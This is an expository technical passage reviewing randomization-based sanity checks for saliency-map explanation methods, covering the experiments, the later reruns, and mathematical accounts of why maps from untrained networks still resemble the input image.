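Independent randomization randomizes the weights of one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which isolates the influence of each layer. Cascading randomization can't do this, because by the time it reaches a low layer, every layer above it is random too.

The main experiment used a widely distributed copy of Inception v3 whose top five predictions include the correct ImageNet class 93.9 per cent of the time. The network consists largely of blocks, each with filters of several sizes. Adebayo and colleagues randomized it block by block in 17 steps, from the class scores to the first convolutional layer. In each block they replaced the filter weights, the biases and the variables of batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. They drew the new values from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution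 gave the same results.

They repeated the test on two small networks for MNIST digits and for Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One was a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and a test accuracy of 99.2 per cent. The other was a multi-layer perceptron with a test accuracy of 98.7 per cent. In a multi-layer perceptron, every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, and the design does not reflect the layout of an image.

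### Results by method and by measure

The table gives the results of cascading randomization, mainly on Inception v3. A dash means that Adebayo and colleagues do not comment separately on that combination.

| Method | By eye | Spearman, absolute maps | Spearman, signed maps | SSIM | HOG similarity | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | – | About 0 almost at once | – | – | Passes |
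| Grad-CAM | Changes | – | – | In the highest group | – | Passes |
| Gradient times input | Object still recognizable | Stays similar | About 0 almost at once | Stays similar | Stays similar | Mixed |
| Integrated gradients | Object still recognizable | Stays similar | About 0 almost at once | Stays similar | Stays similar | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | In the highest group | Hardly changes | Fails |
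| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | In the highest group | Hardly changes | Fails |

Independent randomization gave similar results. The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed, whichever layer was randomized, and the object's shape remained visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input.

No single measure in the table reproduces the verdicts in its last column. On Inception v3, the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients have the same signed rank correlation, so by that measure all three respond equally well to randomizing the weights. The gradient gets a clear pass and the other two a mixed result because of how the maps look and the measures that agree with visual inspection. SSIM alone would group Grad-CAM with the two methods that fail.

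### What the eye sees and what signed ranks show

In the main example, a photograph of a junco (a small bird), the bird's outline is still visible in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps after several blocks have been randomized. A viewer would probably say that the explanation had stayed largely the same. Absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity support that impression. But signed rank correlation falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. Adebayo and colleagues explain that randomization disrupts the signs of the scores.

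A short calculation shows what a value of zero means here. Suppose that a map has positive and negative scores spread symmetrically around zero, and that a fraction $q$ of its pixels change sign but keep their magnitude. Each of these pixels moves to the mirror image of its old rank, so its contribution to the covariance reverses, and the result is

$$\rho = 1-2q$$

If every pixel changed sign, $\rho$ would be −1, and swapping the colours would recover the old map. A correlation of zero corresponds to $q=0.5$, the value expected if the signs were random. The new map then carries no information about whether a pixel counted for or against the class in the trained network, even if both maps mark the same pixels as strong.

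The gap between the two versions of rank correlation is widest for images with an empty background. On an MNIST digit, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline score the whole background zero in any network. Let $p$ be the fraction of pixels that belong to the digit, and suppose that the two networks' absolute maps rank those pixels in completely unrelated orders. The background pixels all tie for the lowest rank in both maps, and the absolute rank correlation is

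$$\rho_{\text{abs}}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{p^2}{3(1-p)}}$$

For a digit that covers a fifth of the image, this absolute rank correlation is 0.98. If the signs are also unrelated, the maps' signed rank correlation is about zero, because the tied background pixels now fall in the middle of the ranking and no longer separate strong pixels from weak ones. An absolute rank correlation close to 1 on MNIST can therefore occur even when two networks have only the input image in common.

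SSIM and HOG similarity agree with visual inspection, although Adebayo and colleagues calculated them on signed maps. Neither measure responds reliably to changes of sign, so their high values don't show that the signs stayed the same.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) reran the cascade on an Inception network, with ten random draws per layer, in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. They compared ordinary integrated gradients with a version that leaves out the final multiplication by the input. Spearman correlation dropped to nearly zero for both versions once the last layer was random, and it stayed there. Without the multiplication, however, SSIM was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third step onwards. The extra SSIM of the ordinary version therefore comes from the photograph, which is the same before and after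 randomization.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences as positive or negative, and the split did not appear there. Both versions of integrated gradients changed so much after the first step that the median cosine similarity to the original map was close to zero, so the text results alone would not have shown a problem with the method. A text model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and integrated gradients adds up the scores along that list, so the positive and negative contributions of the input largely cancel.

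### A radiograph explained by an untrained network

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the junco and similar images that looking at maps does not distinguish networks that have the same structure but very different weights. In a medical example, they trained an Inception v4 network to predict children's ages in months, using several thousand skeletal radiographs from a Radiological Society of North America challenge. They made a guided backpropagation map for one radiograph, replaced all of the network's weights with random ones, and made the map again. They describe the two maps as "virtually indistinguishable".

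They show only one radiograph and one method, and report no similarity score for the pair, but the example is enough to make their point. A radiologist who finds the first map convincing because it follows the bones that matter for judging age would have to find the second just as convincing, although the second network has learned nothing about bones or age. The map's match with anatomy therefore can't be evidence that the network has learned anatomy. Visual inspection could reveal a destroyed explanation only if the maps of untrained networks looked wrong, and with this method they do not.

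Adebayo and colleagues judged for themselves whether maps looked similar and did not recruit viewers, which weakens their argument. A NeurIPS reviewer of their draft raised two questions that the experiments leave open: what conclusions people are supposed to draw from explanation maps, and whether the tests help to find methods that people interpret correctly.

How the maps are drawn also affects what a viewer can notice. Adebayo and colleagues show each map twice, once with absolute values and once in diverging colours, which give positive and negative scores different hues. Someone who sees only absolute values cannot notice that the signs have been scrambled, because that version omits them. A careful viewer might notice it in the diverging version. At least for integrated gradients and gradient times input, part of what they call the danger of visual assessment therefore comes from showing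 only absolute values. Diverging colours would not help with guided backpropagation, because its signed maps also hardly change after randomization.

### Grad-CAM: one method, two verdicts

Adebayo and colleagues list Grad-CAM with the gradient as a method that passes, because its maps visibly change. In the caption to their SSIM results, however, they describe the curves for Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation as "clustered together at the top". They do not discuss the discrepancy. Either a high SSIM should count against Grad-CAM as well as guided backpropagation, or it proves little by itself about guided backpropagation.

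The likely reason is that opposite slopes barely lower SSIM in maps as smooth as these. The effect is stronger on Inception v3 than on VGG because its last grid has only 8 × 8 cells, each stretched to about 37 pixels per side at image size. Differences in level also lower SSIM only slightly. If a window averages 0.5 in one map and 0.3 in the other, the mean-comparison factor is still 0.88. SSIM is exactly 1 in windows where both maps are zero, which are common in Grad-CAM maps.

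Grad-CAM's high SSIM is thus partly due to the smoothness of its maps, and the visible change may well be real. Whether an SSIM is high for two Grad-CAM maps depends on the SSIM between unrelated Grad-CAM maps, which will differ from that between unrelated gradient maps. Comparing the SSIM curves of different methods on one plot therefore mixes the effect of randomization with the smoothness of the maps.

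### Training on shuffled labels

For the label randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of them. Deep networks can do this by memorizing individual images. On new images the network did no better than chance, since there was nothing general to learn. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network that had the same architecture but was trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

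A saliency method that produces the same map for a network trained on real labels and one trained on random labels cannot be explaining the relation between images and labels. For example, if the explanation of a CT scan does not change when the network is retrained with randomly assigned diagnoses, it had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

They ran this test on the small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST and measured the change with the two versions of rank correlation. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation responded this time, but in the network with shuffled labels it still assigned positive scores to most of the digit, which a viewer could easily accept as an explanation. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign. The shape of the digit remained,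 most clearly on MNIST, as the calculation for empty backgrounds predicts, though they saw similar effects on Fashion MNIST.

The main advantage of this test over random weights is that both networks are trained, which answers the complaint that nobody needs to explain a network with random weights. But the expected outcome is less certain. A NeurIPS reviewer of the submission from Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorize the image. To remember that a particular 3 belongs to class 7, a network must still recognize that 3, and it will probably use the strokes. Maps that highlight the strokes for both networks could then be right in both cases. The reviewer still expected some difference and, after reading the response to the reviews, still thought the paper lacked a thorough discussion of this test.

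### How secure is the failure of the guided methods?

One reviewer also thought that the draft by Adebayo and colleagues described guided backpropagation incorrectly, and asked whether the code was right. The reviewer noticed that the guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them. The two should differ, because guided Grad-CAM multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM. In one example, the top left corner was zero in the Grad-CAM map but not in the guided Grad-CAM map.

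Adebayo and colleagues report that randomizing the weights changes Grad-CAM but barely changes guided Grad-CAM, which is the product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. These results seem to conflict, because if Grad-CAM changes and guided backpropagation does not, their product should change wherever guided backpropagation is nonzero. The two findings are compatible if Grad-CAM changed only mildly, so that fine detail from guided backpropagation dominated the comparison. An error in the code would also explain them.

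Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, support the second possibility. They write that the original implementations of both guided methods were flawed, and that Adebayo referred them to a paper by Sixt and colleagues on this point. They also reran independent randomization on Inception v3 and four other image networks, using 900 ImageNet images. All seven methods they tested passed, including the two guided ones.

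Sriram and Conati correctly observe that the 2018 paper never defined how similar two maps must be for a method to fail. They chose an SSIM of 0.99 as the threshold because values of 0.99 and above correspond to "excellent" in an earlier mapping from SSIM to people's ratings of picture quality. For each method they averaged $1-\text{SSIM}$ over all layers and images, and the method passed if the average was at least 0.01. A method whose maps have an SSIM of 0.97 after every randomization therefore passes easily, even though the match counts as "good" on the same rating scale. The threshold detects whether maps change at all, as Sriram and Conati intended, but Adebayo and colleagues had asked for a substantial change. The ratings are also for damaged photographs, and nothing suggests that they apply to explanation maps.

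A threshold this strict is also a problem for methods that involve randomness, such as LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of an image, records the network's outputs and fits a simple model to them. It normally draws these copies at random, so two runs on the same network can differ by more than the threshold allows. LIME reached the highest possible sensitivity on one network, ResNet50. Interpreting this result would require the SSIM between two LIME maps of the unchanged network, which would show how much of the difference comes from LIME's randomness.

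Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) provide the more informative evidence in *When Explanations Lie*. They ran the cascade with separate software on 200 images per network, including the ImageNet networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and measured the change with SSIM. Randomizing the last layer of VGG-16 left the guided backpropagation maps identical. That layer determines which class the network predicts, so a map that doesn't depend on it can't explain the prediction. Several other methods that replace the gradient with their own rules also failed, including common variants of LRP. They attribute some of these failures to rules that pass back only positive values. With such rules, the signal moves closer to one fixed pattern at each layer, so the last layers change little more than its scale. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference image, was the only method with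 modified rules that passed.

In experiments by Sixt and colleagues, randomizing the last layer occasionally reversed the sign of the whole map for some LRP variants. They therefore calculated SSIM twice, once with the map and once with its negative, and kept the higher value. Under this rule a complete reversal counts as no change, while signed rank correlation would give −1 for the same pair. The rule is sensible for testing whether the last layer affects anything beyond the sign, but it would be a poor choice for a user who reads red as evidence for a diagnosis and blue as evidence against it.

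Taken together, the reruns give good support to the finding that guided backpropagation fails the test, at least for changes to the last layer of VGG-16. Even Sriram and Conati, who concluded that it passes, found it least sensitive on VGG-16 and the two ResNet networks. They found it more sensitive on Inception v3, the network in the original experiment, so the original finding of almost no change there is less secure. The evidence that Guided Grad-CAM fails is the weakest, since Sixt and colleagues did not include it. Results also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed a version of the test with specially designed tasks.

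### What a failed or passed test implies

The test works by ruling methods out. Adebayo and colleagues observe that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or data that leave its maps unchanged. Some are harmless, but an invariance is a reason to reject the method when the task requires the maps to respond to that change. Debugging a trained network, for instance, requires maps that depend on its weights, because the bug is in the weights. If the maps stay the same when random numbers replace all the weights, they would also stay the same when training had gone wrong, so they could not reveal the bug.

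The rejection holds only for the task in question. A map that ignores the weights may still depend on the network's architecture, and even an untrained convolutional network picks up some structure in images. Adebayo and colleagues accept such a method for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. Those tasks are rare, since people who ask for an explanation nearly always want to know about the trained model. Adebayo and colleagues also consider methods that fail the test unsuitable for finding outliers in the data and for explaining the relation that the model learned between inputs and outputs.

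A saliency method that passes the test depends on the model but may not be faithful to it. The first NeurIPS reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper similarly observed that the criterion can identify bad explanations but not really good ones. Sriram and Conati likewise treat sensitivity as necessary for faithfulness, to be followed by other tests. Binder and colleagues go further and reject the test as a criterion for ranking methods.

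*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascade to a new image network and reports low rank correlations between the maps before and after randomization. The paper interprets this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The experiment supports only the much weaker claim that the maps depend on the randomized weights. A faithfulness test is needed to determine whether they mark the regions that the network relied on.

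Rejecting a method also requires deciding when two maps are similar enough to count as unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues derive their approach from the statistical randomization test, in which a researcher calculates a quantity for many random shuffles of the data and checks how unusual the observed value is among them. The saliency version has no such distribution and no cut-off, and in their 2018 paper they judge each case from the maps and the curves together. The lack of a cut-off hardly matters for guided backpropagation on the radiograph, because no reasonable cut-off would separate two maps that look the same. It matters a great deal for integrated gradients, which would pass on signed ranks and fail on absolute ones, and for Grad-CAM, which gets opposite results by eye and by SSIM. In these cases the outcome depends on the measure, so a researcher should decide before running the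 test whether the task depends on the signs of the scores, their location or both.

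## Why maps from a randomized network still look like the image

The bones in the radiograph stayed visible in the saliency map after every weight in the network was randomized, so learning cannot have put them there. Randomization does not change the input image, the architecture or the rules of the explanation method, and each of these can make the map resemble the image.

The image appears most directly in a saliency map when the method multiplies by it. For a linear model $S(x)=w\cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ for every image, while integrated gradients with baseline $x'$ gives $(x-x')\odot w$. With random weights, the gradient map is white noise, and the integrated gradients map is that noise multiplied by the image's difference from the baseline. A viewer can still recognize the image because scores tend to be larger in magnitude where it differs more from the baseline.

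### Edges from a random filter

The plain gradient has no such factor, but outlines can appear in it too. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a very small network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results (sum-pooling):

$$S(x)=\sum_{i,j}\max\big(0,(w*x)_{ij}\big),\qquad (w*x)_{ij}=\sum_{k,l=-1}^{1}w_{kl}\,x_{i-k,\,j-l}$$

Each pixel contributes to nine filter outputs. A small change to pixel $(i,j)$ changes the output at position $(i+k,j+l)$ by $w_{kl}$ times the change, but this reaches the sum only if the ReLU there is active. Let $a$ be 1 at positions with an active ReLU and 0 elsewhere. The gradient is then the sum of the filter weights over the active neighbours:

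$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k,l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

The image affects this gradient only through the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. In a uniform area, a filter's output is the pixel value times the sum of its nine weights. If all pixel values are positive, the sign of the output depends only on that sum, so each filter's ReLUs are either active in all uniform areas or inactive in all of them. A dark wall and a bright sky therefore get the same gradient.

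The pattern can change at an edge. For a vertical edge between a dark area with value 0.2 and a bright area with value 1, only the column sums of the filter matter. Suppose these are −2, 2 and 1 for $l=-1$, 0 and 1.

| Column of the image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU active | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
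| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU in column 3 is off, so columns 2, 3 and 4 each lose one term of the sum, and a line appears on a uniform background. Another random filter would give different numbers, perhaps with opposite signs, but any line would appear in the same place.

Only some filters produce the line. A filter with only positive weights keeps every ReLU active on positive pixels, so its gradient map is flat. If the nine weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, this edge changes the state of at least one ReLU in about 28 per cent of draws. Real layers have dozens or hundreds of filters, so some will almost certainly respond to the edge. Many networks also take pixel values centred on zero. Dark and bright areas then have opposite ReLU states, and one gets a gradient of zero while the other gets the sum of the weights, so the map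 can show a whole silhouette.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps" a similar principle applies to stacked layers. Sum-pooling is also a special case, because it gives every filter output the same positive weight in the final score. The last layer of a classifier has both positive and negative weights, and this difference matters a great deal.

### The comparison with an edge detector

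Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanation maps of a trained Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, which calculates differences between neighbouring pixels. Guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that had responded least to randomization, matched the edge detector most closely by SSIM. They then removed everything but the edges from a photograph and made new maps. The new maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM looked much like those for the full photograph. They conclude that saliency methods mostly use the edges of the image, although this comparison supports the claim only for the two guided methods.

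Edge detectors often mark what a person would consider relevant, because people recognize a bird in large part by its outline. A viewer who knows that the network answered "junco" will readily accept the outline as the reason for that answer.

Maps that look like edge drawings can still depend on the model, so their appearance alone is not a reason to reject a method. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, which produces a soft mask of the pixels that suffice for the model. The masks can resemble the output of an edge detector. But after all parameters were randomized, the masks for 100 ImageNet images had a mean Pearson correlation of only 0.28 with the originals, and the areas above a threshold of 0.5 had an overlap of 4 per cent of their union. A fixed edge detector would have scored 1 on both measures.

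### Guided backpropagation partly recovers the input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* why guided backpropagation maps resemble the input image so closely. They start with a network with one layer of $N$ convolutional filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. Every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

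Let $y$ be the patch of $p$ pixel values under the filters at one position, $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$, and $v_i$ the weight that connects its output at that position to the class score. The guided backpropagation map at this patch is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,v_i)\;w_i\;\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]$$

The last factor keeps only the filters that responded to the patch. A filter responds if its weights point at least slightly in the direction of the patch, meaning that $w_i\cdot y$ is positive. Over many random filters, the components at right angles to the patch cancel out and the component along it remains:

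$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Guided backpropagation has already set the negative $v_i$ to zero, so it adds these filters with nonnegative weights. The sum for each patch is therefore a copy of that patch, and the overlapping copies add up to the image. The class affects the map only through the $v_i$, whose average is the same for every class.

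The plain gradient uses $v_i$ instead of $\max(0,v_i)$. Positive and negative values are equally common, so the copies of the patch cancel. Nie and colleagues prove that this gradient is approximately Gaussian noise, with only a faint trace of the image in its variance. Sum-pooling sets every $v_i$ to 1, so with many random filters the plain gradient of a sum-pooling network would also recover the image. The edges in that small network are therefore a better model of guided backpropagation than of the gradient of a real classifier.

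#### Conditions and exceptions

The proof needs enough filters to make the average accurate, and this number grows in proportion to the filter size $p$. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1.

They also assume that all patches have the same norm $\lVert y\rVert$, which is not true of photographs. Without this assumption, each recovered patch is divided by its own norm. In the example with the step from 0.2 to 1 and 3 × 3 patches, both uniform areas get a score of 3.0, the dark column beside the edge gets 1.6 and the bright column beside it gets 3.9. For positive pixel values, the "recovered" image is therefore closer to a drawing of the original's edges than to a copy, which fits the resemblance to an edge detector.

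The resemblance requires small filters. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, so $p$ is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced only noise in such a network with 4,096 hidden units. On an image reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

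DeconvNet is an older method that also blocks negative signals but ignores which ReLUs were active on the forward pass. It produces noise in the simple random network, but it recovers the image once the network includes max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window. That value usually comes from an active unit, so pooling restores the information about active ReLUs that DeconvNet leaves out.

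Nie and colleagues argue that the same calculation applies to a deep random network, because the signal propagated back to the first layer is still approximately Gaussian with mean zero. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of a photograph of a cat.

#### What training adds

The proof does not apply to trained networks because their weights are not independent Gaussian draws. Nie and colleagues describe the result for trained networks as partial recovery, because trained filters respond to certain kinds of patch and the other patches drop out of the map. They compared guided backpropagation on a trained VGG-16 with an edge detector that subtracts the value of each pixel's left neighbour from its own. The resulting pictures were very similar, but guided backpropagation also removed some of the background.

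They located the source of this filtering by mixing trained and random layers. With trained convolutional layers, the maps looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry, while randomizing a middle layer brought back much of the background. So guided backpropagation depends on the model, but mainly on its early layers. The flaw in the 2018 code hid this because, according to Sixt and colleagues, it kept the maps of both guided methods identical when the cascade reached the early layers.

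Nie and colleagues explain the lack of response to the class by arguing that the units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have nearly the same gradient with respect to the image. Their evidence is that the weights of two such units have similar histograms, which is weak support because two lists of weights can have the same histogram and still be unrelated entry by entry. Their direct measurement is more convincing. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the maps for two randomly chosen classes were much closer together for guided backpropagation than for the gradient, although the gradient's noise would account for some of that gap.

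### Backward passes that lose the last layers

Some variants of LRP also lose information about the class, but for a different reason. They keep only the positive contributions when they redistribute relevance, which is known as the $z^+$ rule. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below in nonnegative shares that add up to 1. Sixt and colleagues prove that repeating this step through many layers erases the differences between the signals that entered at the top.

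Suppose a layer has two units. The first passes 60 per cent of its relevance to lower unit 1 and 40 per cent to lower unit 2, and the second passes 30 per cent to lower unit 1 and 70 per cent to lower unit 2. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, three identical layers turn (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.4), then (0.48, 0.52), then (0.444, 0.556). If it all starts at the second unit, the result after three layers is (0.417, 0.583). Each layer reduces the difference between the two results to 30 per cent of what it was, so after seven layers the relevance at each unit differs by only about 0.0002.

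In general, each layer corresponds to a matrix without negative entries, and the product $C$ of these matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

$$C\approx c\,\gamma^{T},\qquad Cv\approx(\gamma\cdot v)\,c$$

The result is a multiple of the same pattern $c$, whatever signal $v$ the upper layers send down. Normalizing the map removes the scale factor. The shares depend on how strongly the lower units responded to the image, so $c$ reflects the image even when the upper layers are random.

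The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to have a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutional layers meet them less well, because units far apart share no inputs. With 1 × 1 filters, signals merge only within each location, while overlapping filters merge them across the image, but more slowly. The theorem also concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16. Chains of non-negative matrices converged to the limits of floating-point precision after seven multiplications.

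They then sent random signals backwards through real networks. With nearly all the modified backward passes, the results reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. In one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical on VGG-16. Over 200 images, the SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was very close to 1 for these methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

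The argument does not apply to the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients or Grad-CAM, which use the true gradient, or to methods that only alter the input and observe the output. It also does not apply to basic LRP, because it keeps negative contributions, or to DeepLIFT, because its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because the method's additional ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear, so Sixt and colleagues rely on the analysis by Nie and colleagues for that case.

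A common fix applies the basic LRP rule to the fully connected layers and a converging rule to the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues found that randomizing the weights of VGG-16 changed the resulting maps mostly in the brightness of large areas, while the fine structure stayed the same. Similarity can therefore drop moderately even when the upper layers have no influence on which details the map shows. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports an extreme case for its own method, SplitLRP. Replacing the last three layers of VGG-16 with noise left HOG similarity at about 0.99 and Spearman rank correlation at about 1.00.

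### What an untrained architecture contributes

Even without a special backward pass, the activations of an untrained convolutional network already separate objects from their background to some extent. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up the feature maps in the last layer of a ResNet-50, kept the locations above the mean and drew a box around them. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of their combined area. With random weights, 48.2 per cent of the boxes on ImageNet were correct, compared with 51.9 per cent after training. Many of these photographs show one large object, so even a box around the whole image does fairly well, but this kind of localization score is a poor measure of what a network has learned.

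Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds have less texture than objects and that ReLUs are more likely to switch off in areas without texture. Their experiments only partly support this. Replacing the ReLU with an arctan function lowered the accuracy to 36.6 per cent, and removing layers also lowered it. But softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU that never reaches zero, gave 51.0 per cent, so switching off completely cannot be necessary.

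The result changes when a method uses the class. Class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, multiplies each feature map by the classifier's final weight for the class. Its accuracy fell from 52.9 per cent with training to 33.8 per cent without. The object was still in the activations, but random class weights combined them arbitrarily.

Adebayo and colleagues also cite Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, as evidence that the architecture carries information about images. Ulyanov and colleagues took an untrained network that outputs images and fitted it to a single damaged photograph. Such networks fit natural photographs much faster than white noise or shuffled pixels, so stopping early removed the damage. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that these networks fit the coarse, smooth parts of an image first.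 This is a bias toward smoothness rather than information about objects. It appears while the weights are being fitted to the photograph, so it is only indirect evidence about classifiers whose weights remain random.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) is closer to the case of two randomized classifiers. It compares the internal representations of 79 untrained architectures and finds that they share structure far above chance, though this structure differs strongly from what trained networks share. Comparisons with brain scans are less clear. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained network matched responses in early visual cortex as well as a trained one at the training resolution, but both correlations were below 0.05. The untrained network did better than the trained one at a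 higher resolution, which *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) attributes to a normalization convention.

### Why a recognizable object is not evidence that the model used it

The point about the radiograph holds for any object that a map would show anyway. Guided backpropagation outlines a bird whether the network relies on the bird or has only random weights, so seeing the bird in the map is almost no evidence of what the network used.

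Sixt and colleagues point out that photographs in the standard datasets mostly contain one class of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the object the network named, and the problem is easy to miss. They also cite an experiment in which networks classified a cat's shape filled with elephant texture as an elephant. Many modified backward passes highlight contours, so for such a network they would produce a convincing explanation based on shape, even though the network relied on texture.

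A saliency map can also make the opposite error and miss pixels that the network uses. *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (2023) examines a network that uses pixels far from any edge. Guided backpropagation tends to emphasize edges whether or not they matter to the output, so the paper could show this only after modifying the method to measure the effect of whole patches instead of single pixels.

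How much a visible object in a saliency map proves depends on the method. The plain gradient gives noise on a random VGG-16, so an object in the trained network's gradient map shows that the trained weights contributed to the map. But the object may not have determined the class, because the weights could make the same region stand out for every class.

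## What score counts as high: reference values for unrelated maps

The photograph, the architecture and the rules of the explanation method can all make two maps alike, even if the two models learned nothing in common. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without a reference value, which is the score that unrelated maps usually get. A rank correlation of 0.4 between the maps of a trained and a randomized network is high if unrelated maps usually score 0, but not if they usually score 0.4. The reference value depends on the measure, the method, the images and the preprocessing.

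### The 2018 calibration against random noise

In an appendix, Adebayo and colleagues checked whether a high value on each measure is "meaningfully high" by comparing random masks with the maps of 50 ImageNet photographs and with each other. The table gives their averages.

| Pair of maps | Spearman, signed | Spearman, absolute | HOG similarity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and Gaussian noise | −0.0005 | 0.0003 | −0.0016 | 0.0003 |
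| Integrated gradients and Gaussian noise | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0048 | 0.0002 |
| Gradient times input and Gaussian noise | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | −0.0024 | 0.0002 |
| Two masks of Gaussian noise | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | −0.0013 | 0.0002 |
| Two masks of uniform noise | 0.0002 | −0.0015 | 0.078 | 0.0008 |

The gradient maps score within 0.002 of zero on every measure. Only the HOG similarity of 0.078 between two masks of uniform noise stands out, and Adebayo and colleagues do not explain it. It probably comes from the way HOG sorts the differences between neighbouring pixels by direction. In Gaussian noise every direction is equally strong on average, but when pixel values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the bins near the diagonals collect about 15 per cent more strength than the weakest bins. This happens in both masks, so their histograms are slightly correlated. A rough calculation for cells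 of 16 × 16 pixels gives a correlation of about 0.08, close to the reported value. The reference value therefore depends on how the pixel values are distributed, even for pure noise.

The SSIM values in the table are low partly because the noise is strong. Gaussian noise that fills the range from −1 to 1 on a map of this size has a standard deviation of about 0.22. If a gradient map is faint in some window, with a standard deviation of 0.02, its expected SSIM with this noise is at most 0.07 there. Two unrelated gradient maps that are both this faint in the window score 0.82, because the SSIM constants are larger than the maps' variances. The calibration compared gradient maps with noise, while a model randomization test compares gradient maps with each other.

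The calibration shows that none of the measures gives high scores to arbitrary pairs of arrays. But a noise mask has no black background, no trace of the photograph and no smooth regions, while two explanation maps of the same photograph can share all three features for reasons unrelated to the models.

Unrelated maps without negative scores can have a Pearson correlation well above zero if both are zero in the same places. For example, if half of the pixels are zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated magnitudes of Gaussian noise, the expected correlation is 0.47. *Challenging the Black Box* (2024), which compares explanation maps for networks used in agriculture and forestry, scales the maps to the range from 0 to 1 and calculates the Pearson correlation pixel by pixel. It describes a correlation of −1 as an inverted map and 0 as "intuitively random noise", but this reading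 of 0 does not hold for maps that share zeros in this way.

### Pixels that are zero in both maps

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) tested how shared zeros affect rank correlation in *A Note About*, their reply to the workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues. They simulated pairs of random positive vectors with 784 entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and set a growing number of the same positions to zero in both vectors. With half of the positions at zero, the rank correlation was above 0.8.

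The exact value follows from a short derivation. Let a fraction $p$ of the pixels be zero in both absolute maps, and let the remaining scores be positive and unrelated. On a rank scale from 0 to 1, the zeros tie at a rank of $p/2$. The other pixels spread evenly between $p$ and 1, with an average rank of $(1+p)/2$. The two groups differ by one half, which contributes $p(1-p)/4$ to the covariance and the same amount to each variance. Within the nonzero group, the unrelated scores add nothing to the covariance, but they add $(1-p)^3/12$ to each variance. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

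$$\rho=\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}$$

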